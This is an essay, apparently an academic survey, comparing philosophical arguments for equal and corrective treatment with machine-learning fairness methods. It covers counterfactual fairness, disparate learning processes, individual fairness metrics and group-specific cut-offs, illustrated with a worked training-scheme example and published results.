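John Rawls held that people with the same native talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they come from. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, object that this principle leaves out race and sex, which also affect people's prospects. *Reconciling Concern for Fair Equality of Opportunity and Strong Affirmative Action* extends the principle to race, arguing that systemic racism has skewed ideas of merit and desert and that selection procedures need strong affirmative action to be just.

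To apply the principle, selectors need to estimate what would have happened without the injustice. The usual starting point is Johnson's claim that babies of all races have the same range of abilities, which family, neighbourhood and school then stretch or stunt. Suppose that bad schools explain the whole difference between the groups in the training scheme. With equal schools, B would have had 80 high scorers, as A does, and a lottery among the 160 would have given each group 60 places on average. The selectors could match that result by giving 20 of A's places to medium scorers from B. If schools explain only half the gap, B would have had 60 high scorers and about 51 places, so the selectors would move about 11 places. Both figures depend on how much of the gap schools caused, which the table doesn't show. Nor does it show which of B's 80 medium scorers would have scored high.

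Computer scientists have a measure called equality of opportunity that avoids this estimate. It requires that, among people who would succeed if admitted, the same share be admitted from every group. Gajane and Pechenizkiy match it with Rawls's principle, but the two have little in common besides the name. The measure would move about 16 places to group B regardless of what caused the gap, and it counts only people who would succeed now. An applicant whose school left her too far behind to finish the course has no claim under it, although she may have the strongest claim under Rawls's principle.

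The duty to equalise opportunity falls first on whoever runs the schools, and it never fully ends, because each generation of children needs a fair start. By the time someone applies for training, offering them a place may not be the right remedy. An applicant with a medium score has only an even chance of finishing the course, and an extra term of teaching beforehand might help her more than a bonus.

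### Integration

Elizabeth Anderson makes a forward-looking argument. In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), she treats segregation as a main cause of racial inequality because it cuts people off from the contacts, jobs and public services that others enjoy. She also thinks it damages democracy. In an earlier article, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she warns that an elite drawn only from isolated parts of society will be "ignorant of the circumstances and concerns" of other people.

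American colleges usually defended their preferences with another claim, that diversity improves students' education. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives reasons to doubt this, including the example of Spelman College, a black women's college that had one white student among 2,097 in 2017. If racial mixing were essential to a good education, Spelman's graduates must have had a poor one. Military academies instead recruit black and Hispanic cadets because soldiers and citizens are more likely to trust an officer corps that resembles the enlisted ranks. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted this reasoning in 2003 and extended it to law schools because they train many senators and judges. She expected preferences to be unnecessary after another 25 years.

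Under this argument, no applicant has a personal claim to a place. The institutions that train leaders owe integration to the public, and they can drop the preference once ordinary selection produces integration. A fixed bonus suits this purpose badly, because the value to an institution of admitting one more person from B depends on how many it has already admitted. A computer program could recalculate the bonus after each admission and reduce it as B's share grew. Admissions staff have done something similar by hand. The director of admissions at the University of Michigan Law School frequently consulted daily reports on the racial composition of the incoming class.

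### Equal treatment and treatment as an equal

An admissions scheme that promotes integration still denies someone a place, and Ronald Dworkin tried to say what officials owe that person. His answer is usually tested against the *Bakke* case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the medical school of the University of California at Davis reserved 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants. It twice rejected Allan Bakke, a white applicant whose grades and test scores were better than those of most or all of the applicants admitted to those 16 places. He sued, and the Supreme Court ordered the school to admit him.

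Dworkin distinguished two rights. The right to equal treatment is a right to the same share as everyone else, as with votes. The right to treatment as an equal is a right to the same respect and concern when officials decide who gets what. Applicants to a medical school have only the second, since the school can't admit them all. Bakke's loss therefore had to count in the decision, but the gain to the community could outweigh it. The school could not, however, reject him out of contempt for his race. Justice William Brennan, who wanted to uphold the programme, reasoned similarly that the school had not marked Bakke as inferior in the way segregation laws had marked black people.

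Carl Cohen, a critic of preferences, replied that giving moral weight to skin colour is the same injustice in both cases. Yet he accepted that the state may give special help to old and disabled people, because their differences are relevant to that help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which differences are relevant depends on public purposes, so race is relevant to recruitment when the policy is to make white institutions less white. But segregationists had public purposes too, so Dworkin's ban on contempt is also needed to exclude theirs.

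His distinction defends correction against the charge that it insults the people it disadvantages. It doesn't give anyone a right to correction, and a school can't use it to judge whether the gain is large enough. On its own, the distinction supports only the weak version of the corrective conception. Officials owe equal concern to applicants from both groups for as long as they make such decisions.

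The designers of a model would have to give a rejected applicant's loss equal weight whatever her group, and state what gain they expected in return. They would also have to check the records for signs of contempt, because a system like the one at St George's, trained on earlier screeners' choices, could pass on the screeners' prejudices even if its programmers had none.

### Arguments written for algorithms

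*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) draws mainly on the ideas of hierarchy and opportunity. Green uses "formal algorithmic fairness" to mean judging a model only at the moment of decision. His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", also covers what produced the differences between groups and what happens to people with bad scores. His main example is the risk score that American judges consult when deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial. A perfect score would raise no false alarms and satisfy the fairness measures that conflict in COMPAS. It would still send a larger share of black defendants to jail because, Green argues, oppression has created conditions that put black people at higher risk of committing crimes.

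Green proposes reforms before and after the decision rather than a more lenient cut-off for black defendants. He argues that special treatment at the point of decision is often illegal, may stigmatise the people it helps and leaves the surrounding injustice in place. Before the decision, better education, welfare and housing can reduce crime and so narrow the gap in risk between groups. Afterwards, courts can make a high score less damaging by jailing fewer people and offering support to those at risk. Several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending. Green would choose such reforms first and only then consider whether an algorithm could help, for instance by speeding up the removal of old criminal records.

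Someone applying this method to the training scheme would ask why B's schools are worse and why so much depends on 120 places. A believer in equal treatment could ask the same questions. Green presents his method as an escape from the conflict between fairness measures. It might reduce that conflict and lower the stakes over time, but the managers have to choose among 400 people this year, and the method gives them little help with the conflict they face now.

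*Algorithmic Reparation* proposes changing the decision rule itself. One example is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed in 2014 and later retired. The tool learned from ten years of data on a mostly male workforce and marked down applications with signs that the applicant was a woman, such as a degree from a women's college. Davis, Williams and Yang would instead make gender a primary variable, raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and perhaps lower scores that reflect stereotypes of white masculinity. They also suggest a higher risk threshold for black defendants. If a firm can't pursue these goals, they think it shouldn't use machine learning to hire.

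Despite the name, this is not compensation as Thomson understood it. Legal reparations normally require an identifiable culprit, an identifiable victim and a demonstrable link between them. Davis, Williams and Yang drop these conditions because structural oppression rarely works so directly. They are probably right about how oppression works, but the conditions also limited what anyone owed. Without them, Amazon owes women higher scores whether or not it ever discriminated, and Davis, Williams and Yang do not say how much higher or for how long. The proposal makes better sense as anti-subordination, which does not require a culprit. Zhang (2023) points out in *Redress and worldmaking*, a study of housing algorithms, that philosophers dispute what reparations are. The title names two approaches, redressing past wrongs and building a more just world. The Amazon proposal looks more like the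 second, since one of its purposes is to make women's careers in technology seem normal.

Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, applies Bonilla-Silva's account of colour-blindness to researchers in the field. When people discuss equal opportunity in the abstract, they leave out whom institutions have excluded and turn to whether those groups now receive "preferential" treatment. Watson-Daniels urges researchers to challenge work that ignores racial context, attend to the lasting harm of past discrimination, and take the experience of minorities seriously without assuming that every minority researcher is an expert on racism. This is sensible advice about what to study, but it doesn't settle how a lender should use the findings. Someone who knows the history well may still conclude that race should not count in a loan decision.

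Lee (2023) comes closer to offering firms a programme in *Race Aware Algorithms*, written with the Greenlining Institute, a racial-equity organisation. One of its five principles is to optimise an algorithm for racial equity. Another is worded differently in two places. In the overview, firms are to "use race data to advance racial equity", while in the later list they are to collect it "to test for racial discrimination". The later wording describes auditing, but the first could also cover corrective use.

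### Hard cases

The arguments lead to different conclusions when an applicant's group and circumstances don't match. The surgeon's daughter from group B has little claim under the opportunity argument if she went to an excellent school. Under the compensation argument, Thomson held that even women and black people whom nobody had turned away lost confidence and self-respect because of how others in their group were treated. That may be so, but the daughter would still be owed less than a child from a failing school. Johnson observed in 1965 that a growing black middle class was catching up while most black Americans fell further behind.

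The surgeon's daughter grew up in comfort, but this matters less under the other arguments. A group's standing may rise when its members become judges and surgeons, whoever their parents were, and a profession can't integrate without recruits who are likely to qualify. But Anderson also wants elites who understand how people in other social positions live, and the surgeon's daughter may know little about the poorer members of her own group.

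A selector could collect more information to tell her apart from worse-off applicants, but doing so can add to surveillance. Some researchers had proposed making predictions fairer by gathering extra data on the disadvantaged group only. Cooper (2020) objects in *Where Is the Normative Proof?* that this increases the surveillance of people whom the authorities already watch more closely, and spares everyone else.

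Suppose that an applicant from B arrived in the country two years ago. He can't claim compensation for what officials did to B's schools before he came. Johnson drew a similar line when he said that other American minorities had faced prejudice but did not have "the heritage of centuries to overcome". But an employer who dislikes group B will be prejudiced against him regardless of when he arrived, so the argument from hierarchy covers him. That argument therefore needs a category that is too broad for compensation, and a database with a single column for race can't serve both purposes.

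Fiss also applied his principle to immigrants as a group, and argued that laws denying them medical care, education or jobs push them towards pariah status. In Boston Review, one respondent agreed that the Constitution forbids the severe subjugation of groups as well as unfair classification. Another contributor thought that Fiss first had to explain why a country owes newcomers equal treatment at all, and that the explanation lay in the principle against discrimination that he had rejected.

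A poor applicant from group A who went to a bad school is the most awkward case for a bonus by group, because he might lose his place as a result of a bonus for group B. Johnson said that many white people, too, were trapped in "inherited, gateless poverty". Under the opportunity argument, this applicant has the same claim as somebody from B with the same schooling. Dworkin's theory of equality of resources, which Gajane and Pechenizkiy recommend to computer scientists, leads to the same conclusion, because it requires society to offset circumstances that people didn't choose.

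Defenders of the bonus can reply that he doesn't face racial hierarchy on top of his poverty. This may justify extra help for B, but it doesn't justify giving him no help. A rule could include one bonus for bad schooling and another for membership of B, as long as the second reflected something other than schooling, such as prejudice among employers. Otherwise the rule would count bad schooling twice.

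Another problem is how to correct for the disadvantages of people who belong to two groups. A rule that adds a bonus for sex to a bonus for race treats the disadvantages of black women as the sum of those of white women and black men. Intersectionality, the idea that such disadvantages don't simply add up, began as a response to laws that overlooked black women as a group. *Algorithmic Reparation* therefore recommends that designers correct for combinations of gender, race, age, disability and other characteristics. Six yes-or-no characteristics make 64 combinations. If the scheme's 400 applicants were spread evenly, each combination would have about six people, far too few to estimate how much disadvantage it brings.

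Davis, Williams and Yang would give part of this work to professional archivists and curators, who they say have the skill to handle complex identities when selecting data, and part to the communities the systems affect. These people might well notice harms that a formula misses. If the scheme still admits applicants by score, someone would have to convert their observations into a number for each combination.

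## Whether a model can ignore group membership

All these bonuses depend on a record of who belongs to which group. A programmer can build a basic equal-treatment rule by leaving that record out. Researchers have tried this and several stricter versions, but most of the stricter ones need the record.

### Deleting the attribute

Fairness through unawareness requires only that group membership be left out of a model's inputs, and anyone who can see the list of inputs can check this. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) find the approach's simplicity compelling but warn that the remaining inputs can carry the same information in ways that are not obvious at first.

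Trying to make a model ignore group membership may achieve little, as Amazon's recruiting tool shows. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. *A Legal Approach to “Affirmative Algorithms”* (Stanford HAI, 2020) explains that the models did not distinguish between men and women directly. Yet they marked down graduates of women's colleges and penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon had noticed the bias by 2015, and engineers edited the programs to treat such terms neutrally. But the models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, and few people would have thought to list those verbs as proxies for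 gender.

Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, and bias was not the only reason. Dastin's anonymous sources said the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The technology was crude by today's standards, but a better model would probably find more clues of this kind.

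*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "redundant encodings" for other data that reveal group membership. It cites an informal study of Facebook in which the sexual preferences of a man's male friends helped to predict his own. Deleting his stated preference from the data would therefore hide very little. Lenders who practised redlining, the refusal to serve certain neighbourhoods, similarly used addresses as a stand-in for race.

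### Removing the proxies

It is hard to decide which proxies to remove along with group membership. In the training scheme, even the score is a proxy, because 80 of the 120 high scorers belong to group A. If the managers removed everything that carries information about group membership, they would lose the score and have to draw lots. Each group would then get 60 places on average, and the expected number of successes would fall from 96 to 60.

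If a model's inputs are statistically independent of group membership, so is every decision based on them, and each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. Removing every proxy for group membership therefore guarantees statistical parity, which the equal-treatment conception doesn't require. Engineers can remove proxies without deleting whole columns. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, describe methods that alter the data until the inputs no longer reveal the group. To use these methods, engineers need to know the group of each person in the training data.

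A believer in equal treatment will want to keep the score and drop only the arbitrary clues. Even this can go wrong, as an example from Kusner and colleagues shows. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. To simplify, let U be a driver's aggressiveness and accident risk, let A be 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and let the taste for red be X = A + U. Two drivers with U = 2 then have the same risk, but X is 3 for the driver from that race and 2 for the other. An insurer whose model uses only X charges the driver from that race more. If the model also has A, it can subtract A from X and get 2 for both.

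So in this case a group-aware model treats equally risky people alike and a group-blind one does not. Dropping the car's colour as well would remove the unfairness, but the insurer could then no longer use colour to predict aggression. Dwork and colleagues describe a similar problem in recruitment. Suppose one group steers its most talented students towards engineering and another steers them towards finance. A recruiter who ignores group membership and looks for people with a background in economics will pick less talented members of the first group. An economics background is evidence of different things in different groups, like the lukewarm reference in Eidelson's argument.

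### Using the attribute only in training

An employer can also use group membership to train a model but withhold it from the finished model. Lipton and colleagues call such methods disparate learning processes. The learning algorithm receives the features x, outcome y and group z of each past applicant and produces a rule that takes only x. The usual aim is to bring the groups' selection rates closer together without treating anyone differently based on recorded group membership.

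If the other features reveal the group completely, so that z = g(x) for some function g, withholding z from the model has no effect. Any group-aware rule f(x, z) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without receiving z. A programmer could use this method as easily to discriminate against a group as to help it.

The features usually reveal the group only in part. Lipton and colleagues prove that training-only methods then give a poorer trade-off than openly using a separate cut-off for each group. Let p be a person's probability of a good outcome. The accuracy of a rule depends on the sum of p − 0.5 over everyone it selects. For a fixed number of places per group, separate cut-offs maximise this sum because they select the people with the highest p in each group. A training-only method with the same selection rates can match this sum but not exceed it. The proof assumes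 that the true probabilities are known, which in practice they aren't.

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and men averaged 11 years of it while women averaged 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A method developed by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues, which uses gender only during training, raised women's hiring rate to about 105% of men's by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the old rule would have hired, were rejected because their hair was short. Several long-haired men were hired with too little experience to qualify under the old rule.

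Employers would not knowingly include hair length in a hiring model, so the researchers also used real records from about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university over 11 years. Men's and women's admission rates were within one percentage point, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. An ordinary model trained on the altered records admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The training-only method raised this to 77.6% and could go no higher. It turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose files resembled men's. Separate cut-offs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and roughly 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%.

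Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, explain that the applicant's subfield was one clue that made a file look male or female. The method favoured applicants in fields that women had often chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. It therefore did least for women in the fields with the fewest women, and gave future applicants a reason to avoid those fields.

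Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public data sets. The percentages below are the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a share of the other group's, so 100% is parity. The separate cut-offs have the same accuracy as the training-only method.

| Data set | People | Protected attribute | Ordinary model | Training-only method | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
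| Income | 32,561 | Sex | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit default | 30,000 | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee departures | 1,470 | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer departures | 7,043 | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

On the income and credit data, the training-only method left the groups further apart than the ordinary model did, and on the credit data its accuracy also fell from 82% to 74%. This is only one method, and it relies on approximations, so a better one might do less badly. But the proof applies to every training-only method that aims to narrow the gap in selection rates.

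The result is hard to defend under either conception of fairness. Under equal treatment, a rule that rewards long hair because women tend to have it is a preference by sex, even if sex is not an input. Under corrective treatment, the rule is flawed because it helps some men and takes places from some of the women it was meant to help. Lipton and colleagues add that the method tempts employers to collect data that predict sex but have nothing to do with the job, because such data make the method work better.

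### Changing the attribute and its effects

A stricter test is whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal models, took this idea from an American employment case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same (Phenomenal World, 2019).

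*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes counterfactual fairness in similar terms, with all other attributes held constant. On that description every group-blind model would pass. The definition by Kusner and colleagues is more demanding, because it also changes whatever the protected attribute caused. Write A for the attribute, X for the person's other features and Ŷ for the prediction. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every prediction y and every alternative value a′,

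P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

The arrow means that the attribute takes the value shown. To calculate the right-hand side, an analyst uses the person's actual file to estimate the background factors U, which the protected attribute did not cause. The analyst then changes the attribute and works out what the other features and the prediction would have been. For the red-car driver with X = 3, changing race lowers X to 2 and leaves aggressiveness at 2. A model that uses only X fails because its price changes, while one that subtracts A from X passes.

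The simplest way to pass is to use only inputs that the protected attribute does not affect. Kusner and colleagues found no such inputs for predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students, because they judged that race and sex influenced both available predictors, college grades and admission-test scores. So they assumed that a hidden variable, "knowledge", affected all the grades and scores but was independent of race and sex, and they based the predictions on estimates of it. In another version, they used the parts of each student's results that race and sex did not predict.

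The typical prediction error was 0.873 for a model with every input, 0.894 for one without race and sex, and between 0.918 and 0.929 for the two counterfactually fair models. When the researchers simulated changes of race, the predictions of both ordinary models shifted, though less for the model without race and sex. But the test depended on their own causal model being true, and they concede that such models contain assumptions that no data can refute, since infinitely many sets of equations fit the same records.

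The argument depends mostly on the assumption that knowledge has the same distribution in every group. If it does, any gap in grades or scores is an effect of race or sex, and a fair prediction has to remove it. Predictions based only on knowledge will then also have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and statistical parity (also called demographic parity) are practically equivalent, since an algorithm that satisfies parity needs only a trivial change to be counterfactually fair.

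Silva (2024), who helped to devise counterfactual fairness, rejects this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He points out that parity depends only on the data, while counterfactual fairness also depends on what caused the data. For any model that satisfies parity but ignores causes, a critic can construct a causal story that fits the data and in which the model treats individuals unfairly. This is a good argument against inferring counterfactual fairness from parity. But counterfactual fairness still implies parity for models like the law student model, which use only background factors that are independent of the protected attribute.

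If membership of group B accounts for the whole gap in scores in the training scheme, a counterfactually fair selection based on such factors would give each group 60 places on average. Supporters of correction reached the same number by asking what would have happened with equal schools. So a test that starts from equal treatment gives the corrective answer once the model has to ignore the effects of group membership as well as membership itself.

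Designers can avoid this by allowing some of those effects to count. A study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s found that 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in, but the gap disappeared when analysts compared applicants to the same department. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. If designers treat choice of department as a legitimate influence, Berkeley's admissions look fair. If they think sexism steered women's choices, they may want to remove its effect. They can draw the same causal diagram in both cases, so they need another basis for choosing between them.

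### The same person with another race

Some critics think the question behind the test makes no sense. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) gives the standard version: how would someone have fared had "their race and only their race" been different? Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects that race is a social status that slavery, segregation and other institutions created, rather than a separate trait like freckles, and that it affects what everything else about a person means.

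Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a researcher who wants to send employers two résumés that differ only in race and lists a high-school diploma on both. Because many cities have separate and unequal schools, an employer may read the black applicant's diploma as a sign of worse schooling. A diploma from a mostly white school might raise other suspicions, and integrated schools are rare in some cities. She concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present the credential. Two résumés that are identical on paper can therefore describe people who differ in more than race.

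Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the objection to causal models. These models assume modularity, meaning an analyst can change one causal link and leave the others as they are. In the Berkeley diagram, an analyst can change an applicant's sex and hold her department fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the choices and expectations the diagram treats as effects of sex are part of what it is, socially, to be a woman. If so, the analyst can't remove them and still be studying sex. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the related difficulty that, before running the test, an analyst has to decide which imaginary worlds are close enough to ours to count.

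Kusner and colleagues answer that "changing race" is shorthand for many narrower changes, some of which people can make in practice, such as changing the name on a job application. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, develops this point into a fuller defence. In an experiment reported in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received more callbacks. They left out some names, including Maurice and Jerome, that were more common among black Americans but that survey respondents did not associate with black people. The experiment changed a signal of race, rather than anyone's race, and measured how employers responded.

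Weinberger compares this with the art market. By social convention, an original is worth more than a near-perfect forgery. A researcher can test the effect of this convention by changing the label and seeing what buyers offer, without turning a forgery into an original. Similarly, race can be a social creation and still affect a decision through signals that researchers can vary.

The two sides are closer than they first seem, since Kohler-Hausmann calls such experiments important and valuable. She thinks they reveal discrimination because most people already agree that applicants with those credentials deserve the same response, not because the applicants are identical. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that discrimination can be tested, but they want researchers to state their assumptions about what race is and what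 fair treatment requires. For example, when a researcher compares how prosecutors treat black and white suspects with similar criminal records, the choice to hold records constant already reflects a view about which differences may justify different treatment.

Weinberger is right that a name swap can detect when an employer or a model reacts to race, and auditors now run similar tests on language models. But a swap tests only the response to the name, so it can't show whether the applicant would have been better qualified without discrimination at school. The objection is stronger against tests that try to answer that larger question, because they require imagining a whole life. As Weinberger notes, a candidate who had always been of another race might never have applied for the job.

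### Similar people, similar decisions

The method of Dwork and colleagues avoids imaginary lives by comparing real applicants. Its principle is that people who are similar for the purposes of a decision should receive similar decisions. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people x and y under a measure designed for the task, where a small distance means that they are much alike. The rule M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D is the distance between two sets of probabilities. M is fair if, for every pair of people,

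D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

When the only outcomes are admission and rejection, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of admission. If the distance between the two people is 0.1, those chances may differ by at most ten percentage points. A rule that treats everybody identically always meets this condition, so the designers look for the most useful rule that meets it.

By this measure, even the training scheme's common cut-off is unfair if the distance between two applicants is the difference in their chances of completing the course. High and medium scorers are then 0.3 apart, but the cut-off gives high scorers a certain place and medium scorers none, a difference of 1. The best permissible rule is a lottery that gives high scorers a 60% chance of a place, medium scorers 30% and low scorers none. On average, it fills the 120 places, 72 from group A and 48 from group B, and yields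 about 82 successes.

The gap in admission rates falls from 20 to 12 percentage points, the largest gap the measure allows. Dwork and colleagues prove that the gap between two groups can't exceed their "Earthmover distance", the least average distance people would have to move to make one group's distribution match the other's. Here a fifth of group A would have to move from high to low scores, a distance of 0.6, so the limit is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. But the managers could equally treat a 0.8 chance and a 0.5 chance as the greatest possible difference between applicants and set that distance at 1, which would make the original cut-off fair.

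They could also change what the measure compares. Dwork and colleagues mention the view that present qualifications understate the potential of people with worse opportunities. On this view, the strongest members of one group are similar to the strongest members of the other, even if their scores differ. If a finer score let the managers rank everyone within each group, the 50th-best applicant in B, a medium scorer, would count as similar to the 50th-best in A, a high scorer. If the measure puts each such pair at distance 0, both applicants must have the same chance of a place, so the two groups end up with equal admission rates. The same paper describes a separate method, "fair affirmative action", that also requires parity.

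Both conceptions can therefore accept the formula that likes should be treated alike, but the choice of measure determines who counts as alike. Dwork and colleagues call the availability of a suitable measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil-rights organisation might propose it. They think machine learning could help to estimate distances between members of the same group, but that comparisons across groups, on which the two conceptions disagree, may need human judgement.

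### What a blind model can be

A model is blind to group membership in one sense if it never receives the protected attribute, and in another if its decisions stay the same when someone changes a name or another signal of membership in the file. An outsider can check for both kinds of blindness, and a supporter of equal treatment can reasonably demand them. But no useful model can make decisions unrelated to group membership when the groups differ in ways that matter for the decision. Fazelpour and Lipton observe that people who want membership to be irrelevant may mean that it has no statistical connection with the outcome or that it has no causal effect on it, and that these two demands can lead to different verdicts on the same case.

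A more workable demand is that each input should help predict the outcome among people of the same group. In the simulated hiring data, work experience passes this test and hair length fails. Car colour also passes, though the insurer needs to know the driver's race to weight it correctly. The test requires records of group membership, at least for auditing, and an outcome worth predicting. If the outcome is who was hired in the past by managers who preferred men, a word such as "executed" could pass even among women, because the managers may have liked women who wrote like men.

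## How correction is built into a decision rule

Designers who know each person's group can correct a decision by changing the training data, the training itself or the finished model's results. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) list these three stages in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, a paper about LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. Correcting at an earlier stage gives designers less control over who finally gets a place.

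### Changing the data or the training

Reweighting leaves past records as they are but makes some count for more than others when the model learns. A common formula gives each record the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) · P(y) / P(g, y),

where g is the person's group and y the outcome. The top of the fraction is how common that combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Suppose the training scheme has records of 400 past trainees with the same mix of groups and scores as this year's applicants, so that 112 people from group A and 88 from group B succeeded. If group and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 100 successes and 100 failures. A success in B or a failure in A therefore counts as 1.14 records (100/88), and a success in A or a failure in B as 0.89 (100/112). In the weighted records, half of each group succeeds.

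Weighting the records does little for group B. A group-aware model trained on the weighted records would predict a 0.84 chance of success for high scorers in B and 0.76 for those in A, and a 0.56 chance for medium scorers in B and 0.44 for those in A. All 120 high scorers still rank above everyone else, so A keeps its 80 places. If there were only 110 places, the weights would matter, because B's 40 high scorers would be chosen first, as they would under Thomson's tie-break.

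Designers who want a particular result can demand it during training. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) describes the usual form of the problem, which is to predict as well as possible within a numerical fairness limit. With a limit on the gap in selection rates, the program has to

minimise prediction loss, subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B)| ≤ ε,

where Ŷ = 1 is a favourable decision and ε is the largest gap the designers will accept. In the training scheme, replacing one of A's high scorers with one of B's medium scorers costs 0.3 expected successes and narrows the gap by one percentage point. The gap starts at 20 points, so a limit of five points costs 4.5 successes and a limit of zero costs 6.

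Some designers instead add to the loss a penalty for the gap. In this example, the program would make no swaps if the designers valued closing a point of the gap at less than 0.3 successes, and would go all the way to parity if they valued it at more. Both calculations assume that the finished model receives group membership. Without it, the program has to rely on proxies, as in the simulation where a hiring model rewarded long hair.

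### Separate cut-offs

It is simpler to leave the model alone and change what happens to its scores. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, choose a separate cut-off for each group so that some rate comes out equal. They proposed equality of opportunity, which gives favourable decisions to equal shares of the people who would succeed in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B).

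A stricter measure, equalised odds, also requires accepting an equal share of each group's members who would fail. One cut-off per group usually can't meet both requirements, so a group may need two cut-offs, with a lottery for people whose scores fall between them.

Hardt and colleagues compared five rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The data also included people's race and whether they later fell at least 90 days behind on any debt. They assumed a lender who profits from lending to people with at least an 82% chance of not falling that far behind.

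| Rule | How the lender sets the cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | By race, wherever lending stops paying | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | By race, so that equal shares of non-defaulters qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | By race with lotteries, so that equal shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
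| Statistical parity | By race, so that equal shares of each group qualify | 69.8% |

The profit-maximising lender also sets separate cut-offs by race, but only to predict better, so separate cut-offs are not corrective in themselves. Under that rule and the race-blind one, black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than others did, while under parity they found it easier. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any debt to make the rules easier to tell apart, so the percentages illustrate the method rather than a real bank's costs. At the usual cut-off for good loan terms, the risk of default on any debt was 18%, compared with about 2% for default on a new loan.

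They also give an argument for equal opportunity that doesn't depend on history. Credit scores predicted default less well for minority groups than for white people. A race-blind lender can ignore this, because better data on a small group may not be worth the expense, and reliable borrowers in that group lose loans as a result. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions reduce the lender's own profit, so it has a reason to improve them. This is a good argument where better data exist. But some people default because they later lose a job or fall ill, and no lender can foresee all of that when they apply.

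### The training scheme under other rules

The managers can reach statistical parity by giving each group 60 places. A's 80 high scorers draw lots for their 60. All 40 of B's high scorers get in, along with 20 of its medium scorers. Compared with the common cut-off, 20 people with a 0.8 chance of success are replaced by 20 with a 0.5 chance, and expected successes fall from 96 to 90 (48 + 32 + 10).

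For equal opportunity, let a be the number of places for group A. B then has 120 − a places, 40 for its high scorers and 80 − a for medium scorers, and the managers need

0.8a / 112 = (32 + 0.5(80 − a)) / 88.

Group A gets about 64 places and group B about 56. In each group, 46% of the people who would succeed get in, and the expected number of successes is about 91.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* that each such rule assumes something about who has a claim to the benefit. Under statistical parity every applicant has an equal claim, whereas under equal opportunity only those who would succeed have one. They also discuss prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse-off group should count for more. If the benefit is completing the course, replacing a high scorer from A with a medium scorer from B is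 worthwhile only when a success in B counts more than 1.6 times as much as a success in A, because 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Managers who favour the swap would have to defend giving successes in B that much extra weight.

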